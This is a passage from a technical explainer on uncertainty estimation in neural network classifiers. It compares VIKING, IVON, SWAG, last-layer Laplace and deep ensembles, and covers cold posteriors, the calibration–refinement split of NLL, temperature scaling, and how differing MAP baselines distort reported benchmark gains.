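VIKING, which Fadel and colleagues proposed in 2025, drops the assumption that the weights are independent. It still learns only two variances, one for directions in weight space that leave the loss on the training images unchanged and one for all other directions.

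For example, suppose the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has one training point at $x = (1, 1)$ and fitted weights $(1, 1)$. Raising $w_1$ by $t$ and lowering $w_2$ by $t$ keeps the output at the training point at 2, but changes the output at a new point, $(1, 0)$, from 1 to $1 + t$. A large variance in this direction therefore makes the model uncertain about new inputs without worsening the fit. Raising both weights together worsens the fit, so the variance in that direction has to stay small.

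For a real network, let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the loss on each training image. A direction $u$ leaves every training loss unchanged, to first order, if $Ju = 0$. Such directions form the *kernel* of $J$. VIKING draws a random vector $\varepsilon$ with one standard normal number per weight, splits it into its part in the kernel and the rest, and scales the two separately:

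$$\theta = \hat\theta + \sigma_{\text{ker}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{ker}} + \sigma_{\text{im}}\,(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ker}})$$

Training adjusts the centre $\hat\theta$ and the two standard deviations to maximise the ELBO. The kernel is large on CIFAR-10. The small ResNet has 272,378 weights, according to the paper's appendix, and 50,000 training images can rule out at most 50,000 directions, so at least 222,378 remain. This may be the source of the main text's figure of about 220,000 parameters. On MNIST, the LeNet has fewer weights than training images, so the exact kernel could be empty. The practical algorithm is looser because it works from small batches.

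Finding $\varepsilon_{\text{ker}}$ takes the most computation. Computing it exactly requires solving a system of equations with one unknown for every training image, and the solution changes whenever $\hat\theta$ changes. VIKING instead projects onto the kernel of one batch at a time, carrying the result over to the next batch and mixing in fresh noise. Without the fresh noise, a small network on Fashion-MNIST quickly reached the highest training accuracy but generalised worse. Each projection takes ten solver iterations, and each iteration needs a backward pass through the network, which computes gradients. To save time, the experiments start by training the network normally for 20 or 50 epochs. Fixing the trained network and tuning only the two standard deviations worked reasonably well, but not as well as full training.

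VIKING sets the prior precision to the inverse of the kernel variance, $\alpha = 1/\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$. This cancels the kernel variance's contribution to the KL term, leaving weight decay and a penalty on directions outside the kernel. The KL term therefore does not penalize uncertainty that the training data cannot reduce. VIKING beat the MAP network on accuracy and NLL on all four datasets, but these results used a further change to the ELBO, which affects how to interpret them.

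### The shrunken KL term

Many papers that train with the ELBO multiply its KL term by a number $\beta$ below 1:

$$\mathbb E_q\left[\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)$$

Daxberger and colleagues weighted the KL term by $\beta = 0.1$ in their variational baseline. Fadel and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and $10^{-6}$ on SVHN and CIFAR-10. They describe reducing this weight as common procedure and say that the KL term often dominates training otherwise, especially in larger models.

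With a mean-field Gaussian and a prior with variance 1, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 1.81 to the KL term. For the 272,378 weights of the small ResNet, this adds up to about 490,000, or 9.8 for each CIFAR-10 training image. A network that gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a data loss of only 2.3 per image. It also adds little to the KL term, because it requires little more than a final layer close to zero, and the other weights can stay at the prior. The full ELBO can therefore be higher for a network that has learned nothing than for one that fits the data with moderately precise weights. As a result, training widens the distributions of the weights, and the network underfits. More weights make this worse, because the KL term grows with their number while the data term does not.

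Shrinking the KL term fixes this but changes what the method approximates. Dividing the modified objective by $\beta$ does not move its maximum, and gives

$$\mathbb E_q\left[\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)$$

This is again a proper ELBO, but for a model whose likelihood is raised to the power $1/\beta$, as though the training set contained $1/\beta$ copies of each image. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 60,000 images of MNIST count as 600,000. Where the data dominate the prior, standard deviations are multiplied by $\sqrt\beta$, which makes them about a third of what they should be when $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the Gaussian narrows to a point estimate in every direction that the data constrain. Researchers call the result a *cold posterior*.

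The KL weight $\beta$ alone doesn't determine how cold a posterior is, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over images. Training code often averages it, and the KL weight that matches the true ELBO is then $1/N$, which is $2\times10^{-5}$ for CIFAR-10. The formula in the VIKING paper uses the log-likelihood of the full data, so taken literally, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ counts every image a million times. If the code averages the loss instead, each CIFAR-10 image counts 20 times and each MNIST image less than twice.

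The practice has a reasonable defence. Few people believe that the weights of a good classifier come from a bell curve centred on zero, and if the prior is only a convenience, it seems odd to let it outweigh the data. Shen and colleagues likewise allow values of $\lambda$ other than $N$, for example when the model is misspecified, and use the broader term "variational learning" for the general case. A method with a small $\beta$ may still give excellent probabilities, but its success would be evidence for training with well-chosen noise in the weights, and only weak evidence that the posterior under the stated prior would predict well.

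In their main comparison, Fadel and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for VIKING by grid search over three values, but fixed the corresponding setting for IVON at the number of data points, which is the untempered value. Some of the difference between the two methods' results may therefore come from VIKING's extra tuning rather than from the shape of the Gaussian.

### Costs side by side

The storage column below is for the small ResNet at four bytes per number, so one copy of the weights takes 1.1 megabytes. The SWAG row is for $K = 20$.

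| Method | Training | Storage | Passes per test image | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | One network | 1.1 MB | 1 | Learning rate, weight decay |
| Deep ensemble | Five networks | 5.4 MB | 5 | Number of members |
| SWAG | One network plus extra epochs | 24 MB | 30, plus batch-norm updates | Constant learning rate, $K$ |
| Last-layer Laplace | One network plus a pass over the data | 2.8 MB | 1 | Prior precision |
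| IVON | About the same as Adam | 2.2 MB | 1 at the mean, 64 when sampling | Initial $h$, $\lambda$, weight decay |
| VIKING | About ten extra backward passes per step | 22 MB for 20 stored samples | 20 | $\beta$, noise mixing, warm-up |

Daxberger and colleagues timed several of these methods against MAP. Deep ensembles and a mean-field variational method took between two and five times as long for both training and prediction. SWAG almost doubled the training time and made prediction more than ten times slower. Last-layer Laplace added almost no time to either, and sampling the logits instead of using the probit formula made it only about 20% slower. Storage hardly matters for a network this small, but for the ResNet with 21.8 million weights, the same SWAG settings would need about 1.9 gigabytes, compared with 0.4 for an ensemble of five.

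## Why can accuracy, NLL and calibration pick different winners?

Accuracy depends only on how many images a model gets right, and ECE only on how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. NLL depends on both, so its ranking of models can match either one's. For example, two hypothetical models classify images into ten classes. Each has the same confidence in its prediction for every image and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes. Model A is 95% accurate and always 99.5% confident. Model B is 94% accurate and always 94% confident.

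When A is right, the image adds only $-\ln 0.995 = 0.005$ to the total. When A is wrong, the true class has a probability of $0.005/9 = 0.00056$, and the image adds 7.496. The averages are

$$\text{NLL}_A = 0.95 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 7.496 = 0.380$$

$$\text{NLL}_B = 0.94 \times 0.062 + 0.06 \times 5.011 = 0.359$$

A is more accurate, but B has the lower NLL and the lower ECE (0, compared with A's $0.995 - 0.95 = 0.045$). On 10,000 images A makes 100 fewer mistakes, but each of its mistakes adds 1.5 times as much to the NLL as one of B's. If A's confidence were 99% instead of 99.5%, its NLL would be 0.350, below B's.

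The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, but A does better on it, by 0.099 to 0.116. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. Two proper scoring rules can rank a pair of models differently when neither model predicts the true probabilities, and the Brier score penalises a confident mistake much less than NLL does.

Lowering A's confidence to 95% on every image leaves its predictions unchanged but reduces its ECE to 0 and its NLL to 0.308, well below B's. A was already the better classifier, but its overconfidence obscured this.

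### Calibration and refinement

This can be made exact. Collect all the images to which a classifier gives the same probabilities $p$, and let $q$ be the actual frequencies of the classes among them. The average NLL of these images is the entropy of $q$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$, just as for a single image with true probabilities $q$. Averaging over all the different outputs gives

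$$\text{NLL} = \underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\left[H(q)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is zero if the stated probabilities match the frequencies. The refinement term is small if the outputs sort the images into groups that each consist almost entirely of one class. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove a useful equivalent. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is any function that turns its probabilities into new ones, then

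$$\text{refinement} = \min_g \text{NLL}(g \circ f)$$

The best possible recalibration therefore removes the calibration loss and leaves the refinement loss. For model A, the best $g$ replaces 0.995 with 0.95 if the true class is equally likely to be any of the other nine when A is wrong.

Two more models help show what the terms measure. Model C is the earlier classifier that assigns every class a probability of 10% regardless of the image, again on a balanced test set. Model D is right 94% of the time, like B, but its confidence varies. It is 99% confident on four fifths of the images and 74% confident on the rest, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence.

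| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.045 | 0.380 | 0.071 | 0.308 |
| A, recalibrated | 95% | 0 | 0.308 | 0 | 0.308 |
| B | 94% | 0 | 0.359 | 0 | 0.359 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| D | 94% | 0 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.291 |

(A's two parts add up to 0.380 before rounding.)

Model C is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) notes that the same is true of any model that predicts the overall class frequencies for every image. Recalibration cannot improve such a model, because it gives the same output for a cat and a truck. A low ECE is therefore useful only if the model also separates the classes.

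Model D beats the recalibrated A on NLL despite making more mistakes. Most of its mistakes are on images where it is only 74% confident, so a user knows where to look for them. Unlike accuracy, refinement reflects how well a model tells easy images from hard ones. Recalibration therefore removes only one of the reasons accuracy and NLL can disagree.

ECE and the calibration part of NLL can also rank models differently. A gap of 0.045 between confidence and accuracy adds the same amount to ECE at any confidence. In NLL, the gap adds 0.071 when confidence is 0.995 and accuracy is 0.95, but only 0.004 when confidence is 0.545 and accuracy is 0.50. This is because, near certainty, a small change in confidence is a large relative change in the probability left for the other classes. The Brier score splits into the same two parts, and for A the calibration part is 0.002 and the other part is 0.097.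 Overconfidence therefore accounts for almost a fifth of A's NLL but only about 2% of its Brier score, which is why the two scores rank A and B differently.

### Temperature scaling

The usual way to recalibrate a neural network is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Either way, the largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy does not change. In model A, the top logit exceeds each of the others by 7.49. For 95% confidence, this gap must be 5.14, so the right temperature is $7.49/5.14 = 1.46$.

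In practice one picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images held out from training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is an easy problem. With $\beta = 1/T$, the NLL is a convex function of $\beta$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\text{NLL} - \bar H\right)$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the rescaled predictions. This entropy is the NLL that the model would get if its own probabilities were correct. For A it is 0.042 before scaling, compared with an actual NLL of 0.380. The slope is zero when the two agree, and for A they agree at 0.308.

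Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a 1958 calibration test for two-class predictions. It became standard for neural networks after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the larger networks of the time were badly overconfident. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new images, and the extra confidence raises the NLL on those mistakes. In part of one CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse.

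Their CIFAR-10 results contain a real version of models A and B. They fitted each temperature on 5,000 held-out images.

| Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 5.64% | 4.12% | 0.60% | 0.2959 | 0.1718 |
| DenseNet-40 | 5.91% | 3.28% | 0.33% | 0.2228 | 0.1750 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.3285 | 0.2102 |
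| Wide ResNet-32 | 6.96% | 4.52% | 0.54% | 0.3293 | 0.2283 |
| LeNet-5 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.93% | 0.4688 | 0.4590 |

Before scaling, each measure has a different winner. The ResNet with stochastic depth (which skips random layers during training) is the most accurate, the DenseNet has the lowest NLL, and LeNet has the lowest ECE despite making more than twice as many mistakes as any other network. After scaling, the order of the five networks by NLL is the same as their order by accuracy. This is also true of the paper's five CIFAR-100 networks, where two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order by NLL before scaling. After scaling, the top ResNet's NLL is only 0.003 lower than the DenseNet's, so the table is better evidence that scaling can reverse a ranking than that this ResNet is the better network.

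The drop in NLL after temperature scaling also estimates the calibration part, though in principle it is a slight underestimate because a single temperature may not be the best possible $g$. The drop is 0.124 for the ResNet with stochastic depth, or 42% of its original NLL, and 0.010 for LeNet, or 2%. LeNet's ECE was only about a quarter lower than the ResNet's, so most of the difference must come from the confidence levels at which the gaps between confidence and accuracy occur. The ResNet is nearly certain about most images, and a gap of the same size raises NLL more when confidence is close to 1.

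### Training does not minimise both at once

If overconfidence grows while a network is still learning to separate the classes, then stopping at the lowest validation NLL stops too late for one and too early for the other. Berta and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, after every epoch, measured the validation NLL before and after temperature scaling. The calibration part reached its minimum first and then rose, while refinement was still improving. The epoch with the lowest total was a compromise that was best for neither. (For this illustration they left out weight decay, which exaggerates the effect.)

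They explain it much as Guo and colleagues did, but distinguish the network's confidence from the quality of its features. As the network learns to separate the training images, its confidence must become very high to match its accuracy on them. Its accuracy on new images is lower, so the same confidence is too high for those images. The features may still be improving while this happens.

Berta and colleagues also analyzed a solvable case, a linear classifier for two classes with Gaussian features. Refinement depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while calibration also depends on its length, which sets how confident the predictions are. For any direction that is better than chance, temperature scaling finds a length at which the calibration error is zero. Training need not get the direction and the length right at the same time. In their calculations for logistic regression,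 choosing the weight decay with the best refinement and then rescaling lowered the loss by up to 25%, but by 2% in their main example.

The gains on real images were smaller. Berta and colleagues trained two networks ten times each on three datasets, with ordinary weight decay and 10% of the training images held out. They picked the epoch with the lowest validation NLL, measured either before or after temperature scaling. They then applied temperature scaling to the selected networks in both cases before comparing them, so any difference comes from the choice of epoch.

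| Network and dataset | Test NLL, epoch chosen by NLL | Test NLL, epoch chosen by NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 ± 0.004 | 0.154 ± 0.005 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 ± 0.004 | 0.120 ± 0.002 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 ± 0.008 | 0.983 ± 0.008 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 ± 0.007 | 0.771 ± 0.004 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 ± 0.003 | 0.119 ± 0.002 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 ± 0.002 | 0.109 ± 0.001 |

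The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The effect is clear on CIFAR-100, smaller on CIFAR-10 and absent on SVHN. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, choosing the epoch by plain validation accuracy worked almost as well, with an NLL of 0.155 and an accuracy of 95.1%. The epoch with the lowest NLL had an accuracy of 94.6%.

This affects comparisons between uncertainty methods because each method either starts from an ordinary trained network or is compared with one. That network will look like model A if training stops at the best validation accuracy, and more like model B if it stops at the best validation NLL. The rule for choosing the MAP checkpoint can therefore, on its own, change how much a Bayesian method appears to improve on MAP.

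### The case for comparing after recalibration

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, concluded that NLL comparisons are meaningful only when every method is evaluated at its own best temperature. A network's temperature after training is accidental, and correcting it means fitting one number, which takes a fraction of a second according to Guo and colleagues. If method X beats method Y only until someone corrects Y's temperature, the advantage came only from the difference in temperature. Ashukha and colleagues call the log-likelihood at the best temperature the calibrated log-likelihood.

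One of their examples uses deep ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They added test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for several randomly altered copies of each image. This made the log-likelihood worse without temperature scaling but better with it, so someone reading only the unscaled results would have rejected a helpful technique. Scaling also shrank the lead of several Bayesian methods over ordinary single networks.

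They also warn against choosing a temperature by ECE, because an infinite temperature, which makes every prediction uniform, would give the optimal ECE. That is true only when the temperature is actually infinite and all the classes tie. At any finite temperature, model A still gets 95% of the images right, so its ECE approaches 0.85 as its confidence approaches 10%.

A good objection to the proposal is that temperature scaling needs labelled images that the network has not trained on, and MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 come with only a training set and a test set. (SVHN also has a set of extra digits, but they are somewhat easier.) Taking the images from the training set leaves the network fewer to learn from, and makes its results hard to compare with those of networks trained on the full set. Taking them from the test set leaves fewer images for the final score. Ashukha and colleagues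 use the test set, but reduce the noise by splitting it in half at random, fitting the temperature on each half and scoring it on the other. They repeat this for five random splits and average the results.

Fitting the temperature can also fail when a network is very accurate. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the network classifies every held-out image correctly, the NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fitted model assigns probability 1 to its predicted class. A network that is 99.8% accurate on MNIST would make no mistakes on 500 held-out images about 37% of the time. A single mistake on the test set would then make the NLL infinite. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing temperatures below 1. Berta and colleagues instead mix a small share of the uniform distribution into the predictions.

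Temperature scaling also corrects only average overconfidence. Suppose a network is right on 90% of the images it classifies with 99% confidence, and also on 90% of those it classifies with 80% confidence. It is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, so any change of temperature that improves calibration on one group worsens it on the other. Wu and Gales fitted a separate temperature for each of six confidence ranges on CIFAR-100 ensembles. ECE fell from 1.82% to 1.20% for a Wide ResNet and from 1.83% to 1.31% for one DenseNet, but rose slightly for another DenseNet and for LeNet. More flexible corrections can make calibration much worse. When Guo and colleagues fitted a full matrix of adjustments to a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5%, whereas a single temperature lowered it to 1.3%.

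Some people want a Bayesian method because they have no spare labels for recalibration, so unscaled NLL is more relevant to them. Scaled NLL also adds less information beyond accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found that the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was already above 0.86 before scaling and rose above 0.95 after it. It is best to report NLL both before and after scaling. The difference shows how much a method gains from fixing overconfidence, and the scaled figure shows whether it gains anything else.

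### Averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident

Averaging predictions never raises mean confidence, so a deep ensemble improves calibration only if its members are overconfident. Five networks like model A, for example, are each 95% accurate and 99.5% confident. If averaging raises accuracy to 95.5% and lowers mean confidence to 97%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.5.

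With five networks whose mean confidence matches their accuracy of 94%, the ensemble's mean confidence can be at most 94%. If the ensemble is right on 95% of the images, it is underconfident by at least one point. Wu and Gales turn this into a general result:

$$\text{conf}_{\text{ens}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{conf}_m \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{acc}_m \;<\; \text{acc}_{\text{ens}}$$

The equality holds because the members are calibrated on average, and the last step holds whenever the ensemble is more accurate than its members are on average. So an ensemble of calibrated networks cannot be calibrated if it improves on their average accuracy. Since higher accuracy is one of the main reasons to build an ensemble, some underconfidence is normal.

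Wu and Gales calibrated the individual members of CIFAR-100 ensembles made of LeNets, DenseNets of two sizes, or Wide ResNets. For every type of network, the averaged predictions were then right more often than their confidence implied. The best temperature for the ensemble was consistently lower than the best one for its members.

The remedy is to average first and rescale afterwards. Averaged probabilities have no logits, but Mattei and Loureiro show that using the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same result as using logits. This raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and divides by the new total. With two classes at 0.90 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.8 raises the larger to 0.94. In Wu and Gales's experiments, rescaling after averaging gave an ECE of 2.19% for the LeNets, compared with 3.24% for rescaling the members first. For the Wide ResNets, the figures were 1.82% and 1.88%.

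Fitting the temperature to ECE can worsen NLL. Wu and Gales chose the temperatures for their smaller DenseNets by minimising validation ECE, not NLL. Rescaling the averaged predictions lowered ECE from 2.54% to 1.83% but raised NLL from 0.670 to 0.685.

### Three winners on MNIST

In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) report a case where a different model scores best on each of accuracy, NLL and ECE. In an appendix, they train four variational networks on MNIST, all with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, and average 50 sampled predictions per image. One is Bayes by Backprop. Two build each weight matrix as the product of two much thinner random matrices, with Gaussian entries in one network and Laplace-distributed entries in the other. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian and is unrelated to the Laplace approximation. The last network, called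 rank-1, keeps ordinary fixed weights and multiplies them by random factors, one for each row and column.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 98.15% | 0.0795 | **0.0082** |
| Low-rank, Gaussian | 97.32% | 0.0924 | 0.0104 |
| Low-rank, Laplace | 97.21% | **0.0607** | 0.0117 |
| Rank-1 | **98.21%** | 0.1156 | 0.0187 |

Rank-1 looks like model A, with the highest accuracy and the worst NLL and ECE. The low-rank Laplace model makes 100 more mistakes than Rank-1 in 10,000 images, but its NLL is about half as large. Better calibration probably doesn't explain its lead in NLL, because its ECE is higher than that of Bayes by Backprop. More likely, it resembles model D and makes most of its mistakes on images where its confidence is low. Toure and Stephens do not report results after temperature scaling, which would help to settle this.

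They used a single random seed, and rank-1 classified only six more images correctly than Bayes by Backprop. When they repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, Bayes by Backprop had the highest accuracy, at 89.21%, and the low-rank Gaussian model had the lowest NLL and ECE. Rank-1 was almost as accurate as Bayes by Backprop, at 89.07%, but its NLL was nearly twice as high (0.693 versus 0.358) and its ECE was three times as high.

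## What do accuracy and NLL show when all four datasets are used?

A ranking on MNIST alone is weak evidence about harder images, because nearly every method classifies about 98% of the digits correctly. Two studies from 2025 compare several methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Differences in how the networks were trained explain the seven points of accuracy that last-layer Laplace appears to add on CIFAR-10. The results also show an ensemble of five networks with a much higher NLL than one network, which violates a mathematical bound unless the ensemble's members differ from the single networks in the same table.

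### How the two studies trained their networks

*Bayes without Underfitting*, by Marco Miani, Hrittik Roy and Søren Hauberg (AISTATS, May 2025), compares methods that start from a trained network. They trained a LeNet on each greyscale dataset with Adam, and a ResNet on each colour dataset with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1. They built the approximations around these MAP networks and averaged 30 sampled predictions per image. For last-layer Laplace, they tried six prior precisions between 0.1 and 100. For SWAG, they used a learning rate of 0.01 and collected 20 snapshots of the weights.

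They also proposed two approximations. The *projected posterior* varies the weights only in directions that leave the network's outputs on the training images unchanged, to first order. The *loss-projected posterior* uses the same directions as VIKING's kernel, which preserve only the loss on each training image. That loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so the probabilities of the other nine classes can still change as long as their total stays the same. This method needs less computation because it fixes one number per image instead of ten.

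Fadel and colleagues presented VIKING at NeurIPS later in 2025. (The conference record lists the first author as Samuel Matthiesen. Roy and Hauberg are authors of both papers.) The VIKING study used a LeNet with 44,426 weights and a ResNet with 272,378. Both studies' ResNets have three groups of three residual blocks (short stacks of layers that add their output to their input), but Fadel and colleagues trained theirs with Adam instead of SGD. Their results are means over three runs, except for the deep ensemble. They trained five networks and combined them once for the ensemble, so its scores have no standard deviation.

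Here are their accuracy and NLL figures for six methods, with the best of each in bold:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.6%, 0.070 | 88.3%, 0.410 | 94.7%, 0.201 | 82.4%, 0.536 |
| Deep ensemble | **99.2%**, 0.078 | **91.0%**, 0.670 | **96.5%**, 0.231 | **91.9%**, 0.486 |
| SWAG | 98.2%, 0.064 | 89.8%, **0.327** | 94.7%, 0.217 | 86.5%, 0.445 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 97.5%, 0.090 | 89.6%, 0.339 | 94.6%, 0.197 | 89.4%, **0.406** |
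| IVON | 98.9%, **0.043** | 89.7%, 0.335 | 94.3%, 0.302 | 83.5%, 0.817 |
| VIKING | 99.1%, 0.055 | 90.0%, 0.332 | 96.0%, **0.177** | 87.7%, 0.407 |

The ensemble has the highest accuracy on every dataset, but no method has the lowest NLL on more than one. The most surprising result is that last-layer Laplace correctly classifies 700 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images than MAP does, even though the method mostly lowers confidence and rarely changes the predicted class.

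### Twelve rows from the earlier study

Fadel and colleagues did not train the networks behind the SWAG and last-layer Laplace rows in the VIKING table. The same figures appear in *Bayes without Underfitting*, as do those for the loss-projected posterior, which the VIKING table lists under its inventors' names. Across the four datasets, these three methods fill twelve rows, each with five means and five standard deviations, and all 120 numbers match to the third decimal place. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce even one row exactly.

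Reusing published baselines is common and saves a lot of computing. Fadel and colleagues mention doing so when they discuss images from unfamiliar datasets, but not when they present accuracy and NLL. The reuse matters mainly because they trained their own MAP networks instead of also reusing the MAP row, and their MAP results differ from those in *Bayes without Underfitting*. Their NLL is better on MNIST (0.070 against 0.080), slightly worse on SVHN (0.201 against 0.188), and much worse on Fashion-MNIST (0.410 against 0.325) and CIFAR-10 (0.536 against 0.422). Their CIFAR-10 accuracy is also lower, at 82.4% against 89.4%. The two ResNets have the same arrangement of blocks, so the training recipe probably accounts for most of this difference.

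The seven-point advantage of last-layer Laplace is therefore the difference between two MAP networks. Laplace started at 89.4% and stayed there.

### Each method against its own starting network

The table below shows the change in accuracy (in percentage points) and NLL relative to MAP; a lower NLL is better. For each method, the upper row gives the change from the MAP networks in the VIKING table, and the lower row gives the change from the MAP networks that the method started from.

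| Method and baseline | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace, MAP of Fadel and colleagues | −1.1, +0.020 | +1.3, −0.071 | −0.1, −0.004 | +7.0, −0.130 |
| Last-layer Laplace, its own MAP | −0.2, +0.010 | −0.1, +0.014 | −0.3, +0.009 | 0.0, −0.016 |
| SWAG, MAP of Fadel and colleagues | −0.4, −0.006 | +1.5, −0.083 | 0.0, +0.016 | +4.1, −0.091 |
| SWAG, its own MAP | +0.5, −0.016 | +0.1, +0.002 | −0.2, +0.029 | −2.9, +0.023 |

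Last-layer Laplace changes accuracy by at most 0.3 points relative to its own MAP network, as the theory predicts. It improves NLL only on CIFAR-10, from 0.422 to 0.406. The MAP network was overconfident there, with a mean confidence of 95.2% and an accuracy of 89.4%, and Laplace lowered the mean confidence to 94.4%. On SVHN, the MAP network's mean confidence and accuracy were both 94.9%, so there was no average overconfidence to correct, and lowering the mean confidence to 94.3% made NLL slightly worse.

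Fashion-MNIST doesn't fit this explanation. The MAP network was overconfident by about four points and Laplace lowered its confidence a little, yet NLL rose from 0.325 to 0.339. This may be because the search over prior precisions in *Bayes without Underfitting* stopped too low, at 100. A very large precision reproduces the MAP prediction, so a search by validation NLL over a wide enough range should rarely end up clearly worse than MAP.

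On CIFAR-10, SWAG was 4.1 points more accurate than the MAP network in the VIKING table, but 2.9 points less accurate than the network it started from. Its accuracy varied far more between runs than MAP's, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points against 0.2, so a single bad run may have pulled the mean down. On SVHN, accuracy hardly changed, but mean confidence fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, well below the accuracy, and NLL rose. A Gaussian that is too wide has these effects. The learning rate controls the width, and on CIFAR-10 it was five times the value Daxberger and colleagues chose. SWAG's clearest gain was on MNIST, where it lowered NLL from 0.080 to 0.064.

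The loss-projected posterior shows the same reversal. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy of 85.5% is 3.1 points above the MAP network of Fadel and colleagues but 3.9 points below its own MAP network. Its NLL there is 2.643, worse than the 2.303 of a uniform prediction. The method guarantees an unchanged training loss only for small changes to the weights, and the error grows with the square of the change, so the sampled networks may be too far from the trained one for the guarantee to hold. The projected posterior, by contrast, matches MAP's accuracy and NLL to three decimals on all four datasets. It therefore brings no improvement on ordinary test images, and its inventors recommend it mainly for recognising images unlike the training data.

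*Bayes without Underfitting* also tests a Laplace approximation that treats the network's weights as independent. It matched MAP on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST it lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5% and nearly tripled NLL, to 0.922. So the choice of Laplace approximation can matter more than the choice between Laplace and another method.

### VIKING against two baselines

Fadel and colleagues trained VIKING, IVON and MAP themselves, so these three rows are easier to compare. VIKING beats MAP on both measures on every dataset. However, the gains are largest on the two datasets where their MAP networks are weakest relative to those of the earlier study:

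| Method and baseline | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIKING, MAP of Fadel and colleagues | +0.5, −0.015 | +1.7, −0.078 | +1.3, −0.024 | +5.3, −0.129 |
| VIKING, MAP of *Bayes without Underfitting* | +1.4, −0.025 | +0.3, +0.007 | +1.1, −0.011 | −1.7, −0.015 |
| IVON, MAP of Fadel and colleagues | +0.3, −0.027 | +1.4, −0.075 | −0.4, +0.101 | +1.1, +0.281 |

With ordinary training, the other study's MAP network, a similar ResNet, reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while VIKING reached 87.7%. Much of VIKING's 5.3-point gain may therefore have been possible without any Bayesian method. This comparison is no fairer than the one that favored last-layer Laplace, though, because a better training setup might have improved VIKING as well.

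Training time could explain part of VIKING's gain. After its ordinary warm-up, VIKING trains for roughly another 50 epochs with the ELBO. If the MAP networks stopped earlier, some of the gain comes from this extra training. Fadel and colleagues list the chosen settings for VIKING and IVON but not for MAP. A useful control would be to train a MAP network, without the random weights, for as long as VIKING.

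SVHN provides the best evidence for VIKING. The two studies' MAP networks differ in accuracy by only 0.2 points there, and VIKING is at least 1.1 points more accurate than both, with a lower NLL. VIKING also beats both on MNIST, but accuracies there are around 99%, so the differences amount to few images.

IVON has the lowest NLL of any method on MNIST, 0.043 against VIKING's 0.055, and is almost equal to VIKING on Fashion-MNIST. On the colour datasets it is far worse than MAP, with an NLL of 0.302 against 0.201 on SVHN and 0.817 against 0.536 on CIFAR-10. It is also underconfident on both colour datasets. On CIFAR-10 its mean confidence is 76.3% and its accuracy is 83.5%, so temperature scaling would probably lower its NLL. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Shen and colleagues, who found that IVON consistently matched or beat Adam when training ResNets from scratch.

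### Seventy-two settings against twelve

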